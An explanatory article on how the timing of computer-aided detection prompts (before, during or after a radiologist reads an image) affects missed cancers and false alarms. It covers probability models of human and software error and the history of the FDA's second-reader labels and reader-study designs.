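# When Machine Detection Cues Appear: Before, During or After a Person Reads the Image

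## The three points at which a machine cue can reach a reader

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that analyses an image and marks places where there may be a target, such as a tumour in a breast X-ray, a nodule (a small round growth) in a lung scan or a vehicle in an aerial photograph. The marks, called prompts, draw the attention of the reader, the person who in most uses still examines the image and decides whether it contains a target. Radiology departments have had such tools for decades, and newer methods have made them much better, as Gleeson, Revel and colleagues note in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging.

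Whoever installs the software must decide when its output reaches the reader. The software can sort the images before anyone opens them, and its output may then determine whether a person examines a given image at all. It can also show prompts while the reader examines the image, or after the reader has examined it alone. The timing affects which targets readers miss, which false alarms they raise, and how much searching they still do themselves.

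### One mammogram under each order

Suppose a woman without symptoms has a screening mammogram (a breast X-ray) that shows a small tumour near the edge of the tissue. The software mistakenly puts a prompt on a harmless knot of tissue and none on the tumour, which makes the tumour an unmarked target.

In second reading, the radiologist first judges the mammogram without prompts, then checks the places the software marks and keeps or revises that judgment. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of detection software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines second reading as one in which the output appears immediately after a conventional reading. If the software fails to mark a tumour, the missing prompt cannot stop the radiologist from finding it in the first reading, although a radiologist with great faith in the software might still drop the finding.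 Radiologists have generally used mammography CAD in this order since its approval in 1998, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

Concurrent reading has no compulsory solo stage. The prompts are available from the start or at any time during the reading. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, for instance, radiologists had a score for the whole examination and, on the image, marks with a score for each finding. The radiologist makes one decision using the image and prompts together, so nobody can say afterwards what they would have decided alone. In the example, the radiologist's eyes may go to the harmless knot first, and the edge of the tissue gets whatever attention remains. But under the FDA definition, the output only has to be available throughout, so a careful radiologist may still look first and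 bring up the marks later.

Prompts on demand appear only where the reader asks. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided detection of masses at mammography*, tested a system that kept each mark and its score hidden until the reader queried that spot. It improved readers' performance, while ordinary prompts did not. Radiologists see a false prompt only if they already have doubts about that spot, but if they never look at a tumour, they won't query it, and a correct mark there stays hidden. Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues, in *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses*, therefore describe the aim as improving decisions rather than reducing oversights. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested a version in which people searched first and then chose whether to see the marks for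 the whole image.

In first-reader triage, software analyses every image before any person does, and its output determines which images people read, in what order, or how many times. For instance, a programme that uses double reading, where two people read each mammogram, could send low-scoring images to only one. Two forms of triage have very different consequences for the woman in the example.

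Reordering the queue changes only the time at which a radiologist reads a patient's mammogram. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) defines such software in US law as notifying clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, without marking a location in the image or removing any case from the queue. Hospitals use these tools for emergencies such as bleeding in the brain, where one deployment cited in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cut the median time to detection from 512 to 19 minutes. The radiologist learns from an alert that the software rated the case as suspicious, but a person still reads every image in full. A wrongly low rating delays the reading of a patient's image. A correct alert for another patient can also delay it, and the FDA lists this among the risks.

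Rule-out software removes a mammogram from the queue if it scores the image low enough, so no radiologist reads it. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, point out that this spares some healthy women a false alarm but can also miss a cancer that a radiologist would have caught.

In writing on CT scans, "first reader" can also mean software that picks out places within a scan for the radiologist to check. *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* describes a version in which the radiologist reviews only the nodules that the software has flagged, so nobody reviews an unflagged nodule even though a person has opened the scan. *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, a trial protocol for CT scans of the bowel, instead has the reader deal with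 the prompts first and then look quickly over the unprompted areas.

### Counting the errors

A miss is a target that the reader overlooks, and a false alarm is a report of a target that is not there. Sensitivity is the share of images with a target that the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of images without a target that the reader calls negative. In screening, a positive call usually leads to recall, meaning the clinic asks the person back for further tests. Prevalence is the share of images that contain a target.

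Figures from American mammography show how these measures combine. Fan and colleagues reanalysed a test on 26,540 mammograms, with a cancer prevalence of 0.7%. Radiologists working alone had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 93.5%. In 10,000 such mammograms, they would find about 63 of the 70 cancers and recall about 645 of the 9,930 women without cancer. They would therefore raise about ten false alarms for each cancer found, even though they read over 90% of mammograms correctly both with and without cancer.

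The original researchers then simulated a rule-out device that removed 19.3% of the images. Sensitivity fell to 90.1% and specificity rose to 94.2%. That means about 70 fewer false alarms per 10,000 mammograms and about one more missed cancer per 30,000. The changes could only go in these directions, because the simulation holds the radiologists' past decisions fixed, so removing images can only delete positive calls, whether right or wrong. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Fan and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate from American screening that treats a miss as 162 times as bad, which makes the trade-off slightly favorable. However, the fall in sensitivity amounts to about one cancer in the test set, and their analysis could not establish a significant improvement.

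Software also misses targets and gives false prompts, but how much its errors overlap with the reader's matters more than either total. Gleeson and colleagues show three lung scans: one in which both the reader and the software found the nodule, one in which only the reader did, and one in which only the software did. A department hopes CAD will add the nodules that only the software finds, but it could lose those that only the reader finds if prompts displace the reader's own search. An average over all images can hide this loss if the gain is larger.

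### Three ways of missing a target

Readers can miss a target even after looking at it. Kundel, Nodine and their colleagues recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules, and used them to sort the misses into three types, which Wu and Wolfe (2019) describe in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the reader noticed anything. In a decision error, they linger or come back, but the reader still does not report the target. Search errors made up about 30% of the misses, recognition errors 25% and decision errors 45%. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, a look had to come within 2.8 degrees of the nodule to count, and a cut-off of 600 milliseconds separated recognition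 errors from decision errors.

These shares are rough. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* argues that a single cut-off may put some misses in the wrong group, because different abnormalities take different times to recognise. The mix also varies with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in chest CT and almost no search errors in a fly-through view of the colon.

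Searching only part of an image can be reasonable, because experts learn where targets do not occur. In one CT study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue, but that area contained 75% of the nodules. Readers can also fail to notice something they look at. When experimenters put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report it, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

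How a correct cue helps depends on why the reader would have missed the target. If the reader would never have looked at it, a plain box is enough to draw their eyes there. If their eyes would have passed over it, the cue gives them a reason to look longer. A target the reader has already considered and dismissed is harder to recover, because a box alone shows only that the software's result differs from the reader's judgment. The reader also needs a reason to trust that result, such as a score with a known record.

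Missing prompts can do harm in the same ways. A reader who relies on the software may skip the unmarked edge of the mammogram or look at it too briefly. The reader may also notice the tumour but dismiss it because the software did not mark it. Psychologists call such errors automation bias, which means giving a machine's output, or lack of output, more weight than it deserves. A false prompt can have the opposite effect, leading the reader to recall a patient for a spot they would otherwise have ignored.

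### What the timing could change

The argument for a late cue is that it does not interfere with the reader's own search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, say that second reading preserves the radiologist's habitual search, whereas concurrent prompts may alter it from the start. Kunar suggests this is because bright marks draw attention whether or not the viewer wants them to, and so can influence the first judgment. Second reading takes longer, since the reader goes over the image and then the prompts, many of them false. Gleeson and colleagues report several chest CT studies in which concurrent reading was faster than second reading and only slightly less accurate.

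When prompts appear only after a reader's first search, what they show can't influence that search. But a reader who knows they are coming may rely on them and search less thoroughly the first time. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image before the prompts appeared than they did when no prompts were due.

Early prompts do not always save time. In a pilot study by Matsumoto and colleagues, three radiologists read chest X-rays with boxes on the images from the start. On images with a correctly boxed nodule, their eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and their gaze covered more of the lungs. All three read the set with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so some of the difference may come from familiarity with the task.

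Rule-out saves time because nobody reads the images that the software removes. Those images also involve no human search to protect or steer. Safety depends on how often the software discards an image that contains a target, and on whether a reader would have found that target.

### Why most of the evidence is medical

Counting misses requires knowing where the targets were, which in medicine often becomes clear later. The FDA guidance lists several ways to establish this for a test image: a biopsy or laboratory test, a follow-up scan or examination, or the judgment of clinicians who take no part in the reading test. By contrast, an analyst who overlooks a vehicle in an aerial photograph may never find out. Regulation also produces evidence, since American rules require makers of several kinds of CAD to show that readers perform better with the software than without it.

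How the software is tested depends on when its prompts appear. With second-reading software, readers can judge each image unaided and then again with prompts in one sitting. Concurrent software requires two separate sessions, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks between them so that readers do not remember the images from the first.

Ground truth is also incomplete in medical screening. As Fan and colleagues note, people whom radiologists do not recall usually get no follow-up examination, so researchers running a trial in live screening cannot identify every miss. Some researchers partly make up for this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Others run enriched reader studies, which use stored images with known outcomes and a far higher proportion of targets than readers see in practice. At a prevalence of 0.7%,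 a reader would have to go through thousands of mammograms to see a few dozen cancers.

Enrichment changes readers' behaviour, however. In a laboratory search experiment that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Her own experiments lower prevalence to 10% and use normal mammograms with tumours pasted in, so the correct answer is certain, but the participants are volunteers with no training in radiology.

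## Probability models of human and machine error under each order

The effect of a cue's timing depends on how the reader's misses combine with the software's. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled this for mammography CAD using reliability engineering, which calculates how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. They treated the radiologist and the software as two parts of one system, which fails if the radiologist does not recall a woman who has cancer. The paper applies its equations only to misses, though they can also describe false alarms.

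They modelled two ways of combining the parts. In "parallel detection", the reader and the software search the image separately, and the reader then judges every spot that either of them picked out. This is second reading in its ideal form. A cancer escapes if both overlook it, or if the reader considers it and decides it is harmless. In "sequential" operation, the reader examines the image and the prompts together, which is concurrent reading. (Radiologists often use "sequential" for second reading, so the word can mislead.)

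The sequential model uses three error rates: how often the software misses a cancer, how often the reader misses one that the software marked, and how often the reader misses one that it did not mark. It makes no assumption about how prompts affect the reader. The parallel detection model assumes much more, including that readers judge a spot the same way whether they or the software noticed it first. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would behave this way even where the rules require a solo reading, so they used the sequential model for their calculations.

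### Misses that the reader and the software share

Suppose readers miss 20% of targets and the software misses 15%. If these misses were independent, both would miss 3% of targets (0.20 × 0.15). But a faint tumour in dense tissue is often hard for both to detect, so shared misses may be more common.

A reader and detection software can miss the same targets more often than their average miss rates predict, even if neither influences the other. If half of all targets are easy and nobody misses them, while the reader and the software each independently miss 40% of the hard half, then each misses 20% of all targets. Multiplying these averages predicts that 4% of targets will be missed by both, but the true figure is 8% because every miss falls in the hard half. Strigini and colleagues account for the difference with a covariance term, which is positive when the same targets are hard for both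 and negative when the software does best on the targets that readers tend to miss.

The overlap between the reader's misses and the software's determines how much the software can add. Suppose the reader misses 20 of 100 targets and the software misses 15. If the software marks everything the reader misses, it can add 20 targets. If its 15 misses all fall among the reader's 20, it can add only five. The error rates are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to predict the benefit. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) report in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* that the two sets of errors were strongly correlated in a British trial of mammography CAD.

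Strigini and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how the benefit of improving detection software depends on which cancers it gets better at detecting. The software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. The reader misses 14% of easy cancers with a correct prompt and 18% of those without. For difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%. If nine cancers in ten are easy, the reader using this software misses 18.9% overall. Cutting the software's miss rate on easy cancers to a tenth only lowers this to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although they are only a tenth of the total, because the reader depends far more on the prompt for those cancers.

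Even if this software never missed a cancer, the reader would still miss 14% of the easy ones and 40% of the difficult ones, or 16.6% overall. Lowering that figure would require the reader to respond better to correct prompts.

In real data, a large gap between the reader's miss rates with and without a correct prompt does not necessarily show that the reader depends on the software. The "difficult" cancers may be a mixture of some that both the reader and the software find and others that both miss, which would produce the gap even if the reader ignored every prompt.

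This is a reason to tune software towards the targets that readers miss. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue in *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on the risks of CAD, that this may help more than raising the software's average accuracy. The software might also give fewer false prompts, since it could be less sensitive to cancers that readers rarely miss.

### Sensitivity under second and concurrent reading

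The same model is easier to use with hits in place of misses. Let p be the chance that the software marks a target. Let h1 be the share of marked targets that the reader finds when working without prompts, and h0 the share of unmarked targets that the reader finds without prompts. The reader never sees the marks in this condition. They only divide the targets into two groups, so that:

Unaided sensitivity = p h1 + (1 − p) h0

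In second reading, the reader first finds the same targets as before. The prompts then point to the marked targets that the reader missed, a share 1 − h1 of that group. If the reader accepts a share a of these, the hit rate on marked targets rises to h1 + a(1 − h1). Nothing changes for unmarked targets, provided that the reader keeps every finding from the first pass:

Second-reading sensitivity = p[h1 + a(1 − h1)] + (1 − p) h0

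The gain over unaided reading is p a(1 − h1), which can't be negative. In concurrent reading, there is no protected first pass, so both hit rates may change. Call the new ones g1 for marked targets and g0 for unmarked targets:

Concurrent sensitivity = p g1 + (1 − p) g0

Concurrent reading finds more targets than unaided reading only if the gain on marked targets, p(g1 − h1), exceeds the loss on unmarked ones, (1 − p)(h0 − g0). Software that marks nearly every target leaves few unmarked ones for readers to miss. But Strigini and colleagues raise the possibility that readers might pay less attention as the software improves. They also point out that cancers are rare in screening, so readers may not see enough of the software's misses to notice the improvement.

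### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A set of 10,000 images contains 100 targets, at most one per image. An unaided reader and the software divide them as follows.

| | Software marks the target | Software does not mark it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reader finds it unaided | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Reader misses it unaided | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Here p is 0.85, h1 is 72/85 (about 0.85) and h0 is 8/15 (about 0.53). The reader alone finds 80 targets.

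In second reading, correct prompts appear on the 13 targets that only the software found. With a = 0.6, the reader accepts 7.8 of them on average, and the total rises to 72 + 7.8 + 8 = 87.8. A reader who accepted every correct prompt would reach 93. The other seven targets are missed because neither the reader nor the software found them.

For concurrent reading, suppose that the reader again finds 79.8 of the 85 marked targets, but that early prompts halve the hits on unmarked ones from eight to four. The total is 83.8, which is four fewer than in second reading but 3.8 more than without software. A study that measured only overall sensitivity would show an improvement, even though four patients whose tumours the reader would have found unaided now receive a negative result.

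Concurrent reading could also perform better than second reading. An early prompt might be more persuasive than a late one because the reader has not yet dismissed the spot. To match second reading despite the four lost targets, the reader would have to accept 11.8 of the 13 new ones, or about 91%. The comparison therefore depends on how timing changes both hit rates, and it cannot be settled with the invented figures.

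In a mammography study reported by Patient Care, a medical news outlet, CAD barely changed sensitivity for cancers it marked (82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it) but lowered sensitivity for cancers it didn't mark from 37.4% to 30.1%.

The 50 readers in the British trial made 2,994 decisions about cancers without CAD and got 741 wrong. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of the 741 cases. Alberdi and colleagues calculated that readers who accepted every correct prompt, and still found every cancer they had found unaided, would cut their miss rate from 24.7% to 14.3%. In the trial, however, CAD made no significant difference. Readers with prompts still missed some correctly marked cancers, and they made errors they had not made without prompts. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) developed a regression method to separate CAD's helpful effects from its harmful ones, and applied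 it to these data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*.

### Rule-out and its ceiling

If triage only reorders the queue and readers behave as before, the unaided formula still applies and only the waiting time changes. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models a clinic with one radiologist who needs ten minutes per image. The software catches 95% of diseased patients and wrongly flags 11% of the others. It shortens the wait for diseased patients by about two minutes in a quiet clinic and about an hour in a busy one.

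Rule-out changes which targets the reader can find. Suppose the software in the invented example now discards 6,000 of the 10,000 images. The remaining 4,000 contain 97 of the 100 targets, including 78 of the 80 that the reader originally found. The software keeps more targets than the 85 it marks because a department can set a much lower threshold for keeping an image than for marking a spot.

No reader can find more than 97 targets, because the other three are in the discarded images. If the reader makes the same decisions as before on the remaining images, the total found is 78. The reader would have found two of the three discarded targets, even though the discarded pile looks very safe at one target per 2,000 images.

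Prevalence among the remaining images rises from 1% to about 2.4% (97 in 4,000). To get back to the original 80 detections, the reader must find 82.5% of the 97 targets. In past decisions, the reader found only 78 of them (80.4%), so they must also find two of the 19 they missed.

That improvement is plausible, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and a radiologist who reads fewer than half the images could spend longer on each. Simulations that hold past decisions fixed omit this improvement. Fan and colleagues expect radiologists to adjust their thresholds to the higher prevalence, and they treat the simulated result as a lower bound on how useful the combination can be. That bound holds only if readers adjust well and remain as good at telling targets from normal tissue. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* proposes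 testing this directly by having radiologists read without software and then with several different rule-out thresholds. The framework's own calculations use hypothetical thresholds.

Shared misses have the opposite effect in rule-out from the one they have in second reading, where a prompt helps most when the software finds what the reader misses. Under rule-out, a target is detected only if the software keeps the image and the reader then finds the target, so the software does least harm when it discards targets that the reader would have missed anyway. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, prove this for several common statistical models of correlated scores. Agreement between reader and software on images with cancer improves rule-out, whereas agreement on images without cancer makes it worse, because the software then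 removes fewer of the reader's false alarms.

Their formula for the share of targets found is one minus the share the reader misses, minus the share the software discards, plus the share that both lose. In the invented example, that is 100 − 20 − 3 + 1 = 78 targets. They also tested the idea on 390 American mammogram images, 119 of them with cancer. Radiologists alone had found 76.3% of the cancers. At one threshold, the software kept 85% of the cancers and discarded half of the images without cancer. If the radiologists' and the software's errors had been independent, the pair would have found 64.9% of the cancers. The pair actually found 69.7%, because the radiologists had also missed many of the cancers that the software discarded. This was still more than six percentage points below what the radiologists had found alone.

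The invented software in the worked example loses one in 40 of the cancers that radiologists would find, a smaller share than the real tools that Fan and colleagues examined. In the American data, removing 60% of mammograms lowered simulated sensitivity from 90.6% to 78.5%, a loss of about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists had found. The loss was smaller in a Norwegian simulation when half of the mammograms were removed, which reduced the cancers found from 6.1 to 5.8 per 1,000 women, but removing 70% reduced them to 5.3.

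### If the first pass gets weaker

The second-reading formula assumes that readers search as well when they expect prompts as they would alone. Suppose instead that the reader's first pass in the worked example finds a tenth fewer targets in both groups. Prompts can recover some of the extra misses among marked targets, but none among unmarked ones. If the reader again accepts 60% of the prompts on missed targets, second reading finds 84.1 targets instead of 87.8. The first pass would have to find about 21% fewer targets before second reading did worse than unaided reading.

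The reader's first judgment can also become less cautious even if the reader searches the image just as carefully. Alberdi and colleagues describe a reader who sees an ambiguous spot and would normally recall the patient. Knowing that the software is about to give its result, the reader provisionally decides against recall and waits for a prompt. If the spot is a difficult cancer, the software is likely to miss it too and give no prompt. The software has then contributed to the miss, even though the reader followed the rules and never changed a decision because a prompt was missing.

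Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Laboratory eye-tracking has shown weaker search when people expect prompts, but *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) found no such loss in readers' accuracy in two studies. It compared unaided readings just before the prompts appeared with unaided readings in a separate session. Three radiologists reading chest X-rays had a sensitivity of 53.7% just before prompts and 53.0% in the separate session. For 19 readers of CT scans of the colon, the figures were 48.7% and 46.6%, with slightly lower specificity before prompts. But readers in a study know that researchers will score their first answer. In a busy clinic nobody may record it, so these results can't rule out a weaker first pass there.

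### If readers withdraw correct findings

The formula also assumes that a missing prompt never makes the reader drop a finding. Rules for second reading may forbid this, and the handbook chapter says that if readers obeyed them, the software "could do no harm" except by weakening the first pass. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers can always obey, because much expert judgment is unconscious and readers may not realise that a missing prompt has reassured them. Software could make readers mark their findings before it shows any prompts, although the chapter warns that this may be cumbersome under a heavy workload.

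In the worked example, a reader who withdrew all eight correct findings on unmarked targets would end with 79.8 correct findings, almost the same as the unaided total. Researchers could then conclude that the software had no effect, even though it had led the reader to find about eight more targets and withdraw eight others.

A reader can reasonably take some reassurance from a missing prompt. Suppose the software puts no prompt on the 15 images with unmarked targets or on 60% of the images without a target. An image without prompts then has about a 0.25% chance of containing a target, compared with 1% before the reader knew the result. For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues say that ignoring missing prompts altogether would not be the best rule in theory.

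But the reassurance is usually too weak to justify dropping a suspicion. By the same figures, a reader who gives a spot a 5% chance of being cancer should lower this to about 1.3% if no prompt appears. If a miss is 162 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the American estimate that Fan and colleagues use, recall is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above about 0.6%. The lack of a prompt is even less reassuring if the spot is subtle, because the software misses subtle cancers more often.

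### The cost of false alarms

Measuring only sensitivity overstates the benefit of second reading. If readers keep all their first findings, prompts can only add positive calls, so false alarms can increase but never decrease. If the software puts false prompts on 40% of the 9,900 images without a target, and these lead the reader to make a new false call on 2% of the prompted images, the department gets about 79 more false alarms with the 7.8 additional targets, or roughly ten false alarms per additional target.

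At the American weight of 162, this is a very good trade, because finding 7.8 more targets would justify up to about 1,260 false alarms. Fan and colleagues estimate a lower weight of 111 for European double reading, which would still justify about 870. Both weights come from how many false alarms experienced radiologists accept to find one more cancer, not from measured harm to patients. This method assumes that the radiologists already strike the best balance between misses and false alarms.

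The same weights are less favourable to rule-out. At the American weight, losing two targets would be acceptable only if the software also prevented 324 false alarms. An American radiologist with a specificity of 93.5% would raise about 644 on the 9,900 images without a target, so rule-out would have to prevent about half of them. In the American simulation, removing 60% of the mammograms lowered the false-alarm rate from 6.5% to 3.4%, which would prevent about 307 here. If the reader's decisions stayed the same, rule-out would therefore fall slightly short of the required 324, even with the generous sensitivity assumed for the invented software. The case for it would then rest on the time saved by not reading 6,000 images.

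## The regulatory record: from second-reader labels to concurrent use

On 26 June 1998, the FDA approved the first mammography CAD on the American market, R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker, for second reading only. It marked regions of screening mammograms for the radiologist to check after the initial reading. The approval statement in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database gives the aim as "minimizing observational oversights", meaning things the radiologist failed to notice.

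### The ImageChecker and its successors

Mammograms were still on film in 1998. The ImageChecker scanned them with a laser, and its computer searched the digital copy for signs of cancer. In the procedure the FDA (1998) described, the radiologist first examined the films in the usual way and then switched on the system, which highlighted suspicious areas on a video monitor. The radiologist then rechecked those areas on the films for anything missed.

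The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers American screening found, it missed another 20. Radiologists overlooked about half of those 20, while the other half had visible signs but looked benign. This split is close to the one from eye-tracking of chest X-rays, where search and recognition errors together made up 55% of misses. The FDA reported that detection rose from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88 with the ImageChecker. If prompts help only with overlooked cancers, radiologists using the software would have had to catch nearly eight of the roughly ten they had overlooked. The software could then have failed to mark, or radiologists could have rejected correct prompts for, only about two of the ten, unless prompts also changed radiologists' minds about some benign-looking cancers.

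The FDA's outside advisers had endorsed ImageChecker unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. The FDA then approved two rival products with almost the same wording, MammoReader on 15 January 2002 and Second Look on 31 January, for bringing regions to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading. A decade later, the phrase "after completing an initial read" appeared in the 2012 approval reproduced in Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* and the 2013 approval reproduced in its *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*.

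The main evidence for Second Look came from testing the software on past mammograms, not from radiologists reading with prompts. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002), the company collected 377 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign up to two years before the screen that led to a cancer diagnosis. Three other radiologists reread them without knowing the outcome. In 177 cases, at least one of the three asked for further tests at the spot where the cancer later appeared. The software marked 62.7% of these.

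The researchers then estimated how many of the marks a radiologist would have acted on. They weighted each marked cancer by the share of the three rereaders who had picked it out, so a cancer picked out by two of them counted as two-thirds of a detection. The total was 80.3 cancers, or 26.2% of the 306 missed cancers that might have been visible. The researchers considered this a minimum because some rereaders may have overlooked a cancer that they would have acted on with a prompt. But the calculation assumes that the software does not affect the radiologist's first pass.

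A second study measured whether the prompts led to more work-ups. Ten radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms and recommended further tests for 657 women before seeing the prompts and 677 after. The FDA summary calls this increase statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap. Overlap is a weak test here, since the same radiologists judged the same mammograms twice and all 20 changes went in one direction. The increase was real but small, at about one extra work-up per 200 women.

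A larger difference appeared before the radiologists saw any prompts. They recommended further tests for 13.3% of women in the months before the study and 16.6% on the first pass during it. The company cited this gap to show how much these rates normally vary. It might also mean that radiologists called more spots suspicious because they knew a machine was about to check their work. A comparison that uses the first pass as its baseline cannot detect such an effect.

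MammoReader's approval rested partly on a different comparison, reproduced on an Innolitics web page titled *SECOND LOOK*, the name of the rival product. Ten radiologists made 1,500 readings with the software and 1,500 without it, using 300 examinations, so each radiologist apparently read each examination once, either with or without the software. They recalled 18.1% of women with the software and 15.1% without, a much larger rise than in the Second Look study. The study design may not be the reason, because the products and readers also differed. But comparing separate readings does include any change that the software causes in the first pass.

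The MammoReader data contain another sign that software is more likely to miss the cancers that radiologists also find hard to detect. Three reviewers judged which earlier mammograms of women with cancer would have justified a recall. The software marked 39 of the 53 cancers that all three would have recalled, but only 26 of the 56 that just one would have recalled.

### Why the prompts had to wait

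The ImageChecker approval statement and the Second Look summary do not explain why the radiologist must read first. The closest thing to a reason is in Hologic's *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual*, which covers a later version of ImageChecker. The manual describes the software as an aid to detection rather than interpretation, then immediately instructs radiologists to turn on the marks only after the first reading. It also compares the software to a spellchecker and warns radiologists not to drop a suspicion because the software did not mark the finding.

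The reading order also supported the safety claim. The 2002 FDA summary for Second Look concludes that the risk of missing a lesion is no higher than in unaided screening "when used as labeled". This is true almost by definition if radiologists search normally and keep all their findings. Neither Second Look study tested the effect of looking at the prompts first.

The second-reader role also made commercial sense. According to the same summary, double reading raises sensitivity by 5–15%, but few American clinics used it. Software that checks a radiologist's completed reading could replace the second person, and the MammoReader summary presents it as an alternative to double reading.

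American approval also applies to a particular use of a device. William Sacks, an FDA radiologist, explained this to advisers at a December 2002 meeting about another product (FDA, *Radiological Devices Panel Meeting*, 2001, which misprints the year). He said that one device can have several intended uses, and that a clinical trial tests only the use the company has chosen. He described mammography CAD as a system that prompts radiologists to check whether they have looked "here, here, and here" and leaves the decision to them. On this view, a second-reader label shows which use the company proposed and the FDA accepted, not that the FDA found concurrent reading dangerous.

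### The panels of 2008 and 2009

By 2008, the FDA wanted a common standard for testing CAD, and it convened its radiology advisers on 4 and 5 March. Thomas Gwise, an FDA statistician, said that most companies had applied for second-reader use, according to Medical Device Daily, a trade newspaper. Companies often tested such products by having the same person read each image without prompts and then with them. Gwise warned that readers might unconsciously compete with the software and search harder than usual on the first pass, which would make the software look less useful than it is. Readers might also pay less attention in a test on stored images because no patient depended on the answer.

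The next day's session dealt with lung images. Sophie Paquerault of the FDA told the panel that second-reader use of chest CAD "may not be adequately controlled at the software level", Medical Device Daily reported. Radiologists differed in whether they looked at the prompts during or after their own reading, so the FDA thought companies might need to test chest X-ray software in every reading order. It also worried that prompts could lead a radiologist to stop before searching the whole image or, on CT scans, to lose interest in abnormalities the software was not designed to find.

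The panel gave similar advice on mammography. *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD*, in The Gray Sheet, reports the panel's recommendation that the FDA require companies to test both orders. Such tests would have produced direct evidence on what happens when radiologists ignore a second-reader label. Medical Device Daily objected that the FDA was increasingly requiring companies to test off-label uses as a condition of approval, which the newspaper considered unlawful.

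When the panel met again in November 2009, much of the argument was about whether every product needed a study with human readers. Testing the software alone is cheaper and avoids the variation between radiologists, but it cannot show how radiologists will respond to the prompts. The panel concluded that some new or modified products might not need clinical studies, according to The Gray Sheet's *No Clinical Data Needed For Some Computer-Aided Detection Devices*. Medical Device Daily (2009) reported that members came close to agreeing that software that found fewer targets than before should face a clinical study. They were less sure about software that gave more false prompts, though some thought the extra marks could distract readers from real findings.

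Stephen Vastagh, who represented the imaging industry, complained to the panel that the FDA had not cleared or approved a new CAD product since October 2006, despite an estimated 10 to 20 applications. He blamed a minority of FDA staff who insisted on clinical studies for nearly everything. Leonard Glassman, a radiologist who had chaired the 2008 meeting, argued for moving breast CAD into the less strictly regulated class that already covered other kinds of CAD, which the FDA did in 2020.

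### Two designs for testing the software

The FDA issued its final guidance on reader studies in July 2012. The guidance, which is not binding, leaves the choice of reading order to the company but recommends that the test match the intended use. The 2022 version lists the timing of the prompts among the factors that may affect readers' performance and describes a different test design for each reading order.

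For second-reading software, the FDA suggests a sequential study design. A reader examines an image without prompts and records a judgment, then sees the prompts, often in the same sitting, and records another. When both judgments are made in one sitting, they are only minutes apart, so day-to-day variation in the reader's performance does not affect the comparison.

The weakness is that a reader who expects prompts may hold back on a doubtful spot in the first, unaided judgment, which exaggerates the benefit of the software. Gwise described the opposite bias. The FDA suggests withholding the prompts on a random selection of images, and telling the reader whether prompts are available only after the unaided judgment, so that readers cannot count on help with any particular image. The selection should differ between readers, so that some readers see prompts on each image.

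Another problem is that readers in a sequential study get extra time with each image, and a second look might uncover a few targets even without software. Before the 2008 meeting, AuntMinnie's *CAD vendors hope FDA hearings will clear approval bottleneck* listed, among the questions for the panel, whether the comparison should be with one person reading the image twice unaided. A comparison with the first pass measures the combined effect of the prompts and the extra look, whereas a comparison with two unaided looks isolates the effect of the prompts. Under the guidance, ordinary unaided reading is usually the preferred control, but double reading by two clinicians is also acceptable for second-reading software.

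For concurrent software, the FDA suggests a cross-over design. Researchers divide the images at random into groups A and B. In the first session, a reader examines group A without prompts and group B with them. After at least four weeks, the reader examines both groups again with the conditions swapped. If readers are more tired or practised in one session, this affects both conditions equally and cancels out. However, the design adds random variation, because each reader's two judgments of an image are weeks apart.

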